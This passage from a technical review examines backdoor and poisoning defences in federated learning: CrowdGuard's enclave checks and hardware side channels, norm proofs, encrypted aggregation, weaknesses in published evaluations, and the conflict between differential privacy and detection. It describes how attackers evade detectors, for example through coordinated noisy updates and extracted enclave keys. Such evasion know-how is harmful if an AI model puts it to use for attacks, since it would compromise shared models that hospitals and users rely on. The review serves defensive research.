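Before sending anything, the clients and the server check that the protected areas on each other's machines run the agreed program. Each client then trains a model and sends it, encrypted, to the server's protected area, which forwards it to the other clients' protected areas. There, the program runs every model on the local client's data and records the output of each layer of the network. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to change the outputs of some earlier layers, even if it leaves the final answers on ordinary pictures unchanged.

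To find such changes, the program measures how far each model's outputs are from those of the current global model. It divides this by the same distance for the client's own model, subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. Suppose the distances in one layer are 0.20 for the client's own model, 0.22 for another honest model and 0.50 for a poisoned one:

| Model | Distance | Divided by own distance | Final value |
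|---|---|---|---|
| Another honest model | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned model | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The poisoned model's distance was about twice the honest model's, but its final value is 225 times as large. The program condenses these values from all layers and classes into one number per model and uses standard statistical tests to look for outliers. If it finds any, it splits the models into two groups, removes the smaller group and tests the rest again. Repeating the test helps when different attackers plant different backdoors.

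Each client then sends the server a list of votes, one per model. The server splits the lists into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. Honest clients usually agree on the whole list, so an occasional mistake by one of them has no effect. Like FLAME, this method requires a majority of honest clients. The hardware can't guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can feed false data to the program.

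In the standard test, nine of 20 clients tried to plant a semantic backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model and used a training penalty to make their models look normal. CrowdGuard rejected all the poisoned models and no honest ones. It did the same when Rieger and colleagues varied the backdoor type, the data distribution, the share of attackers (up to 49%) and the strength of the penalty.

The only exception was the first round of training from a random starting point. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the error rates in the results table imply that it rejected them all. Either way, the backdoor didn't work, because the model was still changing too much.

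These rates of 100% are the best of any defence in this section, but they come from the designers' own tests on two small image datasets. Most experiments varied one setting of the same standard test at a time. The main comparison includes six other defences but not FLAME. In a separate test, the same attack reached a backdoor accuracy of 80% against BaFFLe.

Checking 20 models took each client 29.5 seconds on a server processor with Intel's SGX protection, compared with 18.1 seconds without it. That is very little time for a hospital, but with 6,500 clients in a round, each would have to download and check thousands of models, which would take about 2.7 hours even on that processor. Rieger and colleagues suggest letting only some clients vote, but a random selection may contain a malicious majority.

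### When protected hardware leaks

CrowdGuard's privacy depends entirely on the hardware. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have extracted data from such hardware through side channels, unintended signals such as timing. For example, a protected program shares the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, with other software. Another program can time its own use of the cache to work out which memory addresses the protected program has used, and those addresses may depend on secret data.

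CrowdGuard's threat model leaves out attacks like the one in "Software grand exposure: SGX cache attacks are practical" (2017) because countermeasures exist. Alexandra Dmitrienko and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi co-wrote both papers, and Dmitrienko later worked on a countermeasure that moves data around in memory at random. An operator would still have to apply such countermeasures, and they usually slow the program down.

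The threat model also excludes theft of the keys built into the processor, which it uses to prove to others that it is running the agreed program in a protected area. Someone who has these keys can fake that proof and receive everyone's models on an ordinary computer. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from up-to-date server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a malicious hospital would have that access to its own servers.

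A single compromised machine would do more damage under CrowdGuard than in ordinary federated learning, because each client's machine receives every other client's model in every round. One dishonest hospital out of 20 could collect the other 19 models and try to extract patient data from them. It could also use them to make its own poisoned model look more like the others.

Running all the checks on the server would mean fewer machines have to be secure, but the server would need its own test data. Google's production system also has fewer machines to secure because its protected hardware is in its own data centres, but its clients have to trust Google not to tamper with machines it physically controls.

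### Proofs that an update is small

Zero-knowledge proofs require neither a second server nor special hardware. Clients most often have to prove that their update's length is within a limit. RoFL, which Yordanov describes, checks such proofs before it releases the sum of the updates. ACORN (2023) and Armadillo also combine such proofs with secure aggregation.

To see what a limit on update size can stop, suppose ten equally weighted clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 1.00, and no update may be larger than 1.00. The attacker wants the parameter to be 1.50, and the honest updates cancel out.

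| What the attacker does | Valid proof? | New value |
|---|---|---|
| One client sends +5.00 | No | 1.00 |
| One client sends +1.00 | Yes | 1.10 |
| Five clients each send +1.00 | Yes | 1.50 |
| One client sends +1.00 in each of five rounds | Yes | 1.50 |

The limit stops a single client from replacing the model in a single round. An attacker with enough clients or enough time can still replace it, although in practice honest clients would partly undo a slow attack between rounds.

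A limit on length also does not restrict an update's direction. In a model with two parameters, the honest update (0.6, 0.8) and the poisoned update (0.8, −0.6) both have length 1, so both clients can produce a valid proof.

The limit is hard to choose. When Nguyen and colleagues tried fixed limits on network-traffic data, a limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main task accuracy to 0%. A limit of 10 preserved the model but left backdoor accuracy at 100% when at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned. Honest updates also get shorter during training, so a limit that fits the early rounds becomes increasingly loose. FLAME avoids this by setting the limit to the median update length in each round, but a server that can't see the updates would need another private calculation to find the median.

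According to Wang and colleagues, EIFFeL, from 2022, translates existing defences such as FLTrust into arithmetic that can run on hidden updates, so it can check an update's direction as well as its length. They add that EIFFeL needs an honest majority of clients, and that the model may do no better than random guessing if half or more are malicious.

Any such scheme must ensure that clients submit the same update they made the proof about. Otherwise an attacker could prove that a harmless update is small and then send a different one. Nguyen and Thai solve this with commitments. A client can't change a value after committing to it, and nobody else can read the value from the commitment, but anyone can combine several commitments into a commitment to the sum of the values.

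Suppose clients A, B and C commit to 12, 30 and 7, and prove that each value is within the limit. The server combines the three commitments into a commitment to 49. If C then submits 90 instead of 7, the updates add up to 132, which doesn't match. The server can tell from the total that a client cheated, but not which one. An invalid proof does identify the client that sent it, so the server can leave out that client's update and keep the rest.

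### What a server can do with encrypted updates

Nguyen and Thai's system adds up the updates with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The server multiplies the encrypted updates together to produce an encryption of their sum, and a minimum number of clients must cooperate to decrypt it. This form of encryption supports only addition, and filtering the updates would also require multiplying and comparing the hidden values. More powerful forms can do this, but they are usually much slower.

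Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, monitor the finished model in use rather than checking the encrypted updates. They look for neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary images but respond strongly to a trigger. They use a small set of clean images to measure how active these neurons normally are for each class. If an input makes them far more active than that, the system withholds its prediction.

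In a test where the backdoor worked 99% of the time, this method caught every image with the trigger. Its value also depends on how many clean images it rejects, since a diagnostic model that often gives no answer is of limited use. It adds no overhead to training, and the server never needs to see an update.

However, the backdoor remains in the model, so everyone who uses the model has to run the monitor. If one hospital copies the model to a scanner without the monitor, the attacker's trigger will work on that scanner.

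## How far published evaluations can be trusted

Most of the results described so far come from people testing their own defences. Some critics argue that the attacks in these tests are too weak, which makes defences look better than they are, while others argue that the simulated attackers are too powerful, which makes poisoning look more dangerous than it is. A more basic problem, according to Raj and colleagues, is that studies use such different data, attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare.

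### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six common faults in the tests:

| Pitfall | How common it is | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% test only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | Many attacks do little damage on MNIST, whatever the defence |
| Similar clients | About 50% use IID data | Honest updates lie close together, so poisoned ones stand out |
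| Slow training | About 40% have clients take only one training step per round | The attacker gets many more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small settings | Only 24% simulate cross-device learning | The defence may need records of past updates that phones can't provide |
| Simple attacks | About 40% rely on attacks such as random noise or flipped labels | A defence may fail against anything more careful |
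| Global results only | Only 4% report results for individual clients | Harm to some clients disappears in the average |

Slow training, unlike the other pitfalls, makes a defence look worse. In one test on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of single-step training. With federated averaging, the model needed only 50 rounds, and the same type of attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%.

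Average accuracy can hide damage to rare classes as well as to individual clients. Khan and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 ten times as common as each of the others and attacked the model. Overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was 27%, because the model remained much more accurate on the common class than on the rest.

### Three defences on harder tests

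Khan and colleagues then re-tested three different kinds of defence. Trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from the latest change in the global model, and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the predictions. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by repeating the training without the malicious clients. To save time, it estimates most of the honest clients' updates from stored records and only occasionally has clients compute exact ones.

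All three did well on easy data and badly on harder data:

| Defence | Easy data | Harder data |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | MNIST: accuracy fell from 98% to 96% | CIFAR-10: accuracy fell by up to 50% |
| FLDetector | MNIST: caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones | FEMNIST: missed every malicious client |
| FedRecover | MNIST: restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, against 92% before the attack | CIFAR-10: ended 19 points below the original accuracy |

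Khan and colleagues attribute FLDetector's failure to the uneven data in FEMNIST, which comes from thousands of writers. Uneven data also weakened trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, an attack lowered accuracy by 8 points when the data was moderately uneven and by 27 when it was very uneven. A stronger attack, which adapts to the data every round, lowered accuracy by 35 points.

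Khan and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for FLDetector. The attacker makes the same prediction as the server, then deviates from it by about as much as real updates usually do. FLDetector missed every malicious client in 20 of the 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers they tested. Eight of those 20 were on FEMNIST, where FLDetector had already failed without a special attack. In one of the better results, on Fashion-MNIST, it caught 70% of the malicious clients but also removed 62% of the honest ones.

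FedRecover depends on a detector to identify which clients to leave out. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 82% before the attack. Even with perfect detection, it sometimes did worse than retraining from scratch. In one test, it reached about 76% using exact updates from 40 rounds, while ordinary retraining for 40 rounds reached about 80%. Storing the old updates took about 200 GB for a small MNIST model.

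However, Khan and colleagues used only untargeted attacks in these re-tests, because they consider attacks that damage the model on every input to be stronger. They didn't measure backdoor accuracy, so the re-tests can't show whether any of these defences would stop a backdoor. A larger comparison from the same month suggests that some of the advice may not apply to backdoors.

### Seventeen defences under the same conditions

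Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Eight of the attacks were untargeted. The other seven were targeted, and all but one of these were backdoors. With two datasets, two training methods, and both even and uneven data, this made 2,040 combinations. These are the averages for some of the better defences:

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
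|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |

(DnC looks for the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median.)

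FLTrust was the best defence against untargeted attacks, helped by clean data on the server, but nearly half of the targeted attempts on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it. Multi-Krum was best at stopping targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it was worse than no defence against untargeted attacks. FLAME did reasonably well in all four columns.

The results behind these averages vary widely. When clients took several training steps per round on MNIST, targeted attacks succeeded against FLAME 6% of the time with even data and 40% with uneven data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when data is uneven. That seems too pessimistic for CIFAR-10, where targeted attacks succeeded against Multi-Krum 8% of the time with uneven data and several steps per round, and accuracy was 72%.

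The benchmark also shows why advice based on untargeted attacks may not suit backdoors. Without a defence, targeted attacks succeeded more often on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Training for several local steps per round weakened the untargeted attacks but strengthened most of the targeted ones, because the attacker also had more steps to build the backdoor. With this change, the average success rate of the distributed trigger on uneven CIFAR-10 data rose from 54% to 71%.

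Simple attacks were also stronger than Khan and colleagues' criticism might suggest. Averaged over all defences on CIFAR-10, random noise reduced accuracy to 50%, while MinMax, which keeps poisoned updates within the normal spread of honest ones, reduced it only to 66%. The most successful targeted attack on both datasets was BadNets, which trains on pictures with a fixed trigger. An attack designed to look normal loses some of its strength, which is worthwhile only if the defence would have caught a cruder attack. Tests should therefore include both crude and disguised attacks.

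Zhang and colleagues measured running time as a multiple of plain averaging, using a small MNIST model. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and a similar method took between 15 and 53 times as long, and DnC took 735 times as long. Even these multiples may be harmless because averaging is very fast. If averaging takes one millisecond, DnC takes less than a second. At that speed, DeepSight would take about 28 minutes per round based on its published multiple of 1.71 million, though a number that large may be a misprint. FLAME and FLTrust were among the faster defences tested.

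The benchmark uses only two small image datasets, and every client takes part in every round, which is more realistic for a group of hospitals than for a phone network. Most of the attacks were not designed for the defence they were tested against. The rankings also depend on how many clients are malicious. When their share rose from 10% to 48%, Krum's accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%.

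### Attackers with too much power

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) examined how much damage poisoning could do to federated learning in production, meaning systems that serve real users. Two of its four authors worked at Google Research. The paper concluded that federated learning is highly robust under realistic conditions, even with simple, low-overhead defences.

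Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument depends largely on how hard an attack would be to carry out. Many studies assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* would mean 200,000 compromised devices in a system with a million. Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered it impractical for so many devices to coordinate their updates. Mouri and colleagues have since weakened this point about coordination. In their simulations, malicious clients that never communicated still got past most of the defences tested, though not FLTrust. However, their main tests used untargeted attacks and again assumed that 20% of clients were malicious.

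Khan and colleagues tested the effect of scale using text from Stack Overflow, treating each of the site's 342,477 users as a client and selecting 50 per round. An untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of the clients were malicious but none when fewer than 2% were, even though the server used plain averaging. However, 2% of the clients would still be nearly 7,000 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found some effect on other datasets with as few as 0.01% of clients malicious, so no single threshold is safe in every setting.

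This evidence is reassuring about untargeted attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues also focused on that type. An attacker who wants to ruin a model has to outweigh the honest clients on every kind of input. Honest clients may do little, however, to counteract a backdoor triggered by striped walls, because few of them have pictures that would contradict it.

Chen and colleagues extend the criticism to backdoors, objecting to tests in which malicious clients take part on a fixed schedule or the attacker sees honest clients' updates before preparing its own. An attacker would have to wait for honest clients to finish before it could see their updates, and might then miss the deadline for submitting its own. Some attacks would take too long even without the wait. One attack in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark needed 97 times as long as normal training.

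### How many compromised clients it takes

Chen and colleagues show how unrealistic a fixed schedule can be with an example of 100 clients, from which the server picks ten at random each round. They calculate that an attacker must compromise at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients in a round.

If $M$ clients are malicious, the probability is:

$$P(\text{at least 4}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{100-M}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

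Each term in the sum is the probability of picking exactly $k$ malicious clients. The numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ malicious clients and $10-k$ honest ones, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose any ten clients. The formula gives 98.9% for $M = 68$ and 99.1% for $M = 69$, so 69 compromised clients are enough. The figure of 71 is correct if the server can pick the same client more than once in a round, which would make little sense in practice.

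The small error doesn't affect the argument, but the demand for 99% does. An attacker may be satisfied with an occasional good round:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Rounds with at least one among the ten | Rounds with at least four among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 40 | 99.6% | 63% |
| 69 | Almost 100% | 99.1% |

With ten malicious clients, four or more would be picked together in about 16 of 2,000 rounds. This matters less for attacks that need only one malicious client, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' test, where a single client planted a backdoor in a single round. It is a stronger objection to tests that put four malicious clients into every ten-client round, as Subramanian and colleagues did with the distributed trigger. FLAME's poor result in that test is therefore weak evidence about phone networks.

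Chen and colleagues also calculate the chance that an attack lasts five rounds in a row. Because the server picks 10% of clients each round, they put the chance at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call such an attack "almost impossible".

That is the chance that one particular client is picked in five particular rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients doesn't need the same one every time. At least one of the ten is picked in 67% of rounds, so the chance that this happens in five given rounds is:

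$$0.67^5 \approx 0.13$$

The attacker also doesn't need to choose the five rounds in advance. Over 100 rounds, there is a more than 99% chance that at least five consecutive rounds will each include a malicious client. The ten clients would all need to plant the same backdoor, but malware could give them the same instructions from the start.

When rounds are large, random selection gives an attacker a small but steady share of every round. If 1% of phones are malicious and the server picks 6,500 per round, about 65 malicious phones will take part each time and contribute about 1% of the averaged update. A simulation with ten clients per round can't reproduce this, because even one malicious client makes up 10% of the round.

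### Backdoors that come and go

Chen and colleagues also tested up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets of images, text and tables. Between one and ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. They compared an "ideal" setting, in which clients mostly had similar data and equally good devices and connections, with a "practical" one that combined uneven data, slower devices and unreliable connections.

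They argue that backdoor accuracy in the last round is a poor measure because it can change sharply from one round to the next. They take the average over the last 10% of rounds and also report how much it varies. (They call this variation a variance, but their formula gives the standard deviation.) Suppose the last five measurements from two attacks are:

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy in the last five rounds | Last round | Average | Standard deviation |
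|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 90%, 10%, 95%, 5%, 100% | 100% | 60% | 43 points |
| Stable | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Reporting only the last round would make the unstable attack look much stronger, because one round earlier its backdoor worked only 5% of the time. But the attacker needs only one released model to contain a working backdoor, so an unstable attack is still dangerous if the operator releases models often.

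Several attacks worked almost all the time on many datasets in the ideal setting, but the results depended much more on the data in the practical setting. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, an attack with rare inputs remained effective, while model replacement and two other attacks did poorly. On a dataset of shopping histories, the distributed trigger worked well with one particular number of attackers, but main task accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still had high backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets.

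These results support the claim that idealised tests overstate how effective some backdoors are, but they don't show how much random selection contributes. The two settings, as Chen and colleagues define them, differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, but not in how the server selects attackers. The practical setting was also fairly mild, with less uneven data than Zhang and colleagues used. Model replacement depends on enlarged updates. Chen and colleagues rule these out as unrealistic and don't report how much scaling the attack used, so its poor results are hard to judge.

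The experiments tested the attacks without any defence, so they show how dangerous the attacks are but not which defence would help. Having no defence may be a realistic starting point for many operators, since the same study's survey found that most platforms offer no guarantee against poisoning.

### Both criticisms can be right

The two criticisms are compatible because Khan and colleagues mainly criticise the attack methods used in tests, while Shejwalkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mainly criticise the resources that tests give attackers. A paper can get both wrong by giving the attacker 20% of all clients and having each send random noise. Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr co-wrote both *Decoding FL Defenses* and *Back to the Drawing Board*, so they evidently see no contradiction.

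Khan and colleagues' own re-tests, by contrast, can be criticised for assuming too strong an attacker. In most of them, 20% of clients were malicious and the attacker could see every honest client's update. These conditions are reasonable for testing whether a defence can fail, but they can't show how likely it is to fail in a network of phones.

The errors also don't cancel out, because testing with unrealistically many attackers can make a defence look better. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another. Mouri and colleagues found that it did poorly against a few attackers, presumably because they did not form a clear enough pattern, but improved as their number grew, up to a point. A researcher who tested it only with 20% of clients malicious could wrongly conclude that smaller attacks are easier to stop.

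How much weight each criticism deserves depends on the system. For phones, a large share of clients is hard to compromise, which is a good reason to doubt the most alarming results unless an attacker can easily register fake devices. Chen and colleagues consider some assumptions unrealistic for phones, such as an attacker in every round, but these assumptions are normal for a small group of hospitals. The main worry for hospitals is therefore that researchers tested the defence against attacks that were too weak.

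### What a sound test should contain

A test should match the system the defence is meant for. For phones, the researchers should draw clients at random from a large population with a small malicious share, and some devices should be slow or drop out. For hospitals, one or two members should attack in every round. Both tests should vary the number of attackers, starting with one.

The researchers also need results with and without the defence, and with and without an attack:

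| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Normal accuracy of the model | Whether the attack works at all, and how long the backdoor lasts |
| Defence | Accuracy lost and honest updates rejected | Whether the defence stops the attack |

Researchers should test a defence against a crude attack, a strong published attack and one they designed to beat that defence. If the defence is meant to stop backdoors, they should try both artificial and semantic triggers, since untargeted attacks can't substitute for either. At least one dataset should be naturally divided by person or institution, as FEMNIST is, and one should resemble the data that the real system will process.

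Researchers should choose thresholds and other settings in separate runs before the final test. They should report backdoor accuracy over many rounds, including its peak, and error rates for individual clients. They also need to run enough attack attempts, because showing with 95% confidence that a defence misses no more than 1% of attacks takes about 300 attempts without a miss. BaFFLe's perfect scores probably came from only ten injections per setting. Starting each attempt from a saved model, as in BaFFLe's evaluation, would make 300 attempts practical.

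Researchers should report running time in seconds and network traffic in megabytes, measured with as many clients per round as the real system will have. If the defence is meant to work with secure aggregation or differential privacy, they should run the whole test with that protection on, because noise and encryption can change the error rates, running time and traffic. They should also publish the code and the details of each attack, including the trigger, the target label, the share of poisoned examples and any scaling of the updates, so that others can repeat the test.

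## Trade-offs between detection, privacy and usefulness

Differential privacy affects all three requirements. It limits what a model reveals about the people whose data trained it and can weaken a backdoor, but it reduces accuracy. It can also make poisoned updates harder to detect, and how much harder depends mainly on who adds the noise.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set $S$ of possible results:

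$$P[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 for a budget of 1, 148 for a budget of 5 and about 22,000 for a budget of 10, so a budget of 10 gives a very weak formal guarantee.

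Large privacy budgets often protect people better in practice than they formally guarantee. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested a membership inference attack on an image model that four participants had trained together. The attack was right 75% of the time without protection and 55% of the time with a budget of 8.6, compared with 50% for random guessing.

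A designer must choose what the differential privacy guarantee covers and who adds the noise. Record-level privacy protects one record, such as one patient's scan, and client-level privacy protects everything one client holds. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates, combines them and adds noise to the result, so the clients have to trust it. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update.

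Central, client-level privacy also limits what a malicious client can do. Let $D$ include the attacker's data and $D'$ leave it out. If training without the attacker would produce the backdoor behaviour by accident 0.1% of the time, then with a privacy budget of 1 the attacker can raise this to at most 0.27%, ignoring $\delta$. But the budget in the exponent is multiplied by the number of attackers, so five attackers can raise the chance to up to 15%, and with seven the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts them. Local noise does not give this guarantee, because an attacker who controls the client's software can leave the noise out.

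### What noise does to the model and to the detector

Suppose the system clips every update to a length of 1 and uses noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each parameter. With central privacy, the server adds this noise once, to the sum. With local privacy, every client adds it. After averaging, this leaves:

| Clients per round | Largest push by one attacker | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
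| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 6,500 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.012 |

The shift from a single poisoned update is no larger than the typical noise, so it tends to get lost. An attacker who keeps shifting the model in the same direction has more effect, because the shifts add up while random noise partly cancels. After 100 rounds, the total shift is 100 times as large, but the total noise is only about ten times as large.

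The table also shows that central noise reduces accuracy most when there are few clients. If honest clients' updates would all raise a parameter by 0.02, the noise hardly matters with 6,500 phones, but with ten hospitals it is five times as large as that increase.

Local noise interferes with detection, but central noise does not, because the server can examine the updates before adding it. In the earlier threshold example, suspicion scores had a standard deviation of 1 and the average poisoned score was 3 points above the average clean one, so a false positive rate of 2.3% gave a detection rate of 84%. If the clients' noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 2 to every score, the overall standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.24$, and the detection rate falls to 26% at the same false positive rate.

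### Early results in favour of noise

Differential privacy looked like a good defence in the first experiments. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and selected 30 clients per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model classify certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

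Clipping, which limits the length of each client's update, weakened the attack more than adding noise did. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, and a limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a small amount of noise then helped. Sun and colleagues called this combination "weak" differential privacy because they chose the amount of noise to stop attacks, and it was too small to protect privacy. The attack was also much weaker when fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious.

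Naseri and colleagues then tried amounts of noise that do protect privacy. They simulated 2,400 clients, with 24 per round and one of them malicious:

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Clipping only | 37% |
| Weak differential privacy | 16% |
| Local differential privacy, budget of 3 | 10% |
| Central differential privacy, budget of 3 | 6% |

These results suggest that the same noise could provide privacy and protect against backdoors with only a slight loss of main task accuracy, but the local result assumed that the attacker added noise too. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor could work better than with no noise, presumably because the noise weakened the honest updates that would have counteracted it.

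### Noise as cover for an attacker

None of these tests combined the noise with a defence that filters updates. Li and colleagues did this in June 2026, using local, record-level privacy and six filtering defences. In their tests on handwritten digits, six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious. Some attackers added the required noise, some left it out, and some coordinated their updates so that each looked as noisy as an honest one while the backdoor survived in the average. These are the backdoor accuracies for FLAME, which compares the directions of updates:

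| Privacy budget | No defence, attackers add noise | FLAME, attackers add noise | FLAME, attackers leave noise out | FLAME, attackers coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 97% | 69% | 11% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 77% | 65% | 13% | Almost 100% |

(With ten digits, values just above 10% are probably close to chance.)

FLAME worked against all three kinds of attacker at a privacy budget of 10. At a budget of 5, which is still a weak formal guarantee, it stopped only the attackers who left out the noise. Independent noise on many parameters makes any two updates point in nearly unrelated directions, which left FLAME little to compare. DeepSight, which examines how each model behaves, also failed against noise. At budgets of 1 and 5, it kept 4% of the poisoned updates without noise and all of those with it.

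The filters also made the accuracy loss worse. At a privacy budget of 1, when the attackers added noise, FLAME lowered backdoor accuracy by 12 percentage points and main task accuracy by 24, from 79% to 55%. At a budget of 0.5, the model was no longer useful, with or without a backdoor. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues needed a budget of 20 to keep the model useful.

Across four datasets and all six defences, the coordinated attack succeeded 90% of the time on average. In one test, adding extra noise at the server reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 42%, but it also reduced main task accuracy from 88% to 11%. The result is less worrying for phones than for hospitals, because the attackers have to take part in the same training round. When clients were selected at random and 5% were malicious, the attack was weaker and its success varied more between defences. If the server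 added the noise instead of the clients, the attackers would have no client noise to imitate.

Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, a master's thesis at Delft, gives a mathematical reason for the conflict. Suppose a detector sees only noisy updates, and the noise is strong enough that each one reveals at most $b$ bits of information about the true update. Whether the sender is honest can affect the noisy update only through the true one, so the detector also learns at most $b$ bits about that. If honest and malicious senders are equally common, the detector's error rate $P_e$ must satisfy:

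$$H(P_e) \ge 1-b, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A limit of 0.5 bits means any detector is wrong at least 11% of the time. This minimum error rate rises to 32% at 0.1 bits and 44% at 0.01 bits, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The bound applies to a single update from a sender who adds the same noise as everyone else. A detector can get more information by tracking one hospital over many rounds, but so can anyone trying to infer that hospital's data.

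Palanciyan also simulated 20 computers that trained models on handwritten digits without a central server. Each computer exchanged models with its neighbours and cut off any neighbour that looked suspicious. Two of the computers tried to ruin the training, but the simulation included no backdoor attacks. False alarms rose with the noise, and were always high when secret sharing made every message look random.

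With no attack and no noise, accuracy was 94.3%. With strong noise and with secret sharing, it was 92.214%. Because these last two results match to three decimals, the honest computers had probably cut off all their neighbours and trained alone. This also protected them when the two attackers sent random models: accuracy was 53% without noise and 92% with the strongest noise. A detector that rejects every neighbour stops every attack, but the computers then no longer learn from each other.

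### The three-way limit of Allouah and colleagues

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the conflict? Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a limit on what any algorithm can achieve under certain assumptions. There are $n$ clients with $m$ records each, and up to $f$ of the clients, fewer than half, may send anything they like. The server follows the protocol but is curious, so each client has to protect its own messages with record-level differential privacy. The model has $d$ parameters, and $G$ measures how much honest clients' data differs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the honest clients' data must in the worst case be at least:

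$$\frac{d}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} \;+\; \frac{f\,G^2}{n}$$

The first term is due to the privacy requirement alone. It grows with the size of the model and shrinks as clients contribute more data. The last term is due to tolerating attackers, who can hide among the differences between honest clients. More records per client do not reduce it. The middle term is added only when there are both attackers and a privacy requirement.

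For a large model, the middle term is tiny. It is $f/d$ times the first term, which covers privacy alone, so with two attackers and ten million parameters it is one five-millionth as large. Allouah and colleagues point this out, but add that reaching the limit takes a special way of combining updates. With the median, the best guarantee they could give has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term, which would make it twice the first term in this example.

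The paper's own method takes updates from $n$ participants, $f$ of them attackers, and averages the group of $n-f$ updates that vary least in their most variable direction. If two of ten hospitals are attackers, there are 45 groups to check. If 65 of 6,500 phones are attackers, the number of groups has more than 150 digits.

The proof also starts from a simple problem, estimating an average, and works only if the privacy budget is very small. For ten hospitals with 10,000 records each, the budget would have to be below about 0.02. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker bound.

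The theorem does not cover several systems described earlier. Secure aggregation without noise hides individual updates but does not provide differential privacy, so the theorem does not determine what trade-offs it requires. The theorem also does not apply to systems with a trusted server, where privacy and robustness can reinforce each other, according to work cited by Allouah and colleagues. It does not measure backdoors either. It counts an algorithm as robust if the model performs well on the honest clients' data, and a model that misreads only cars in front of striped walls could meet that standard.

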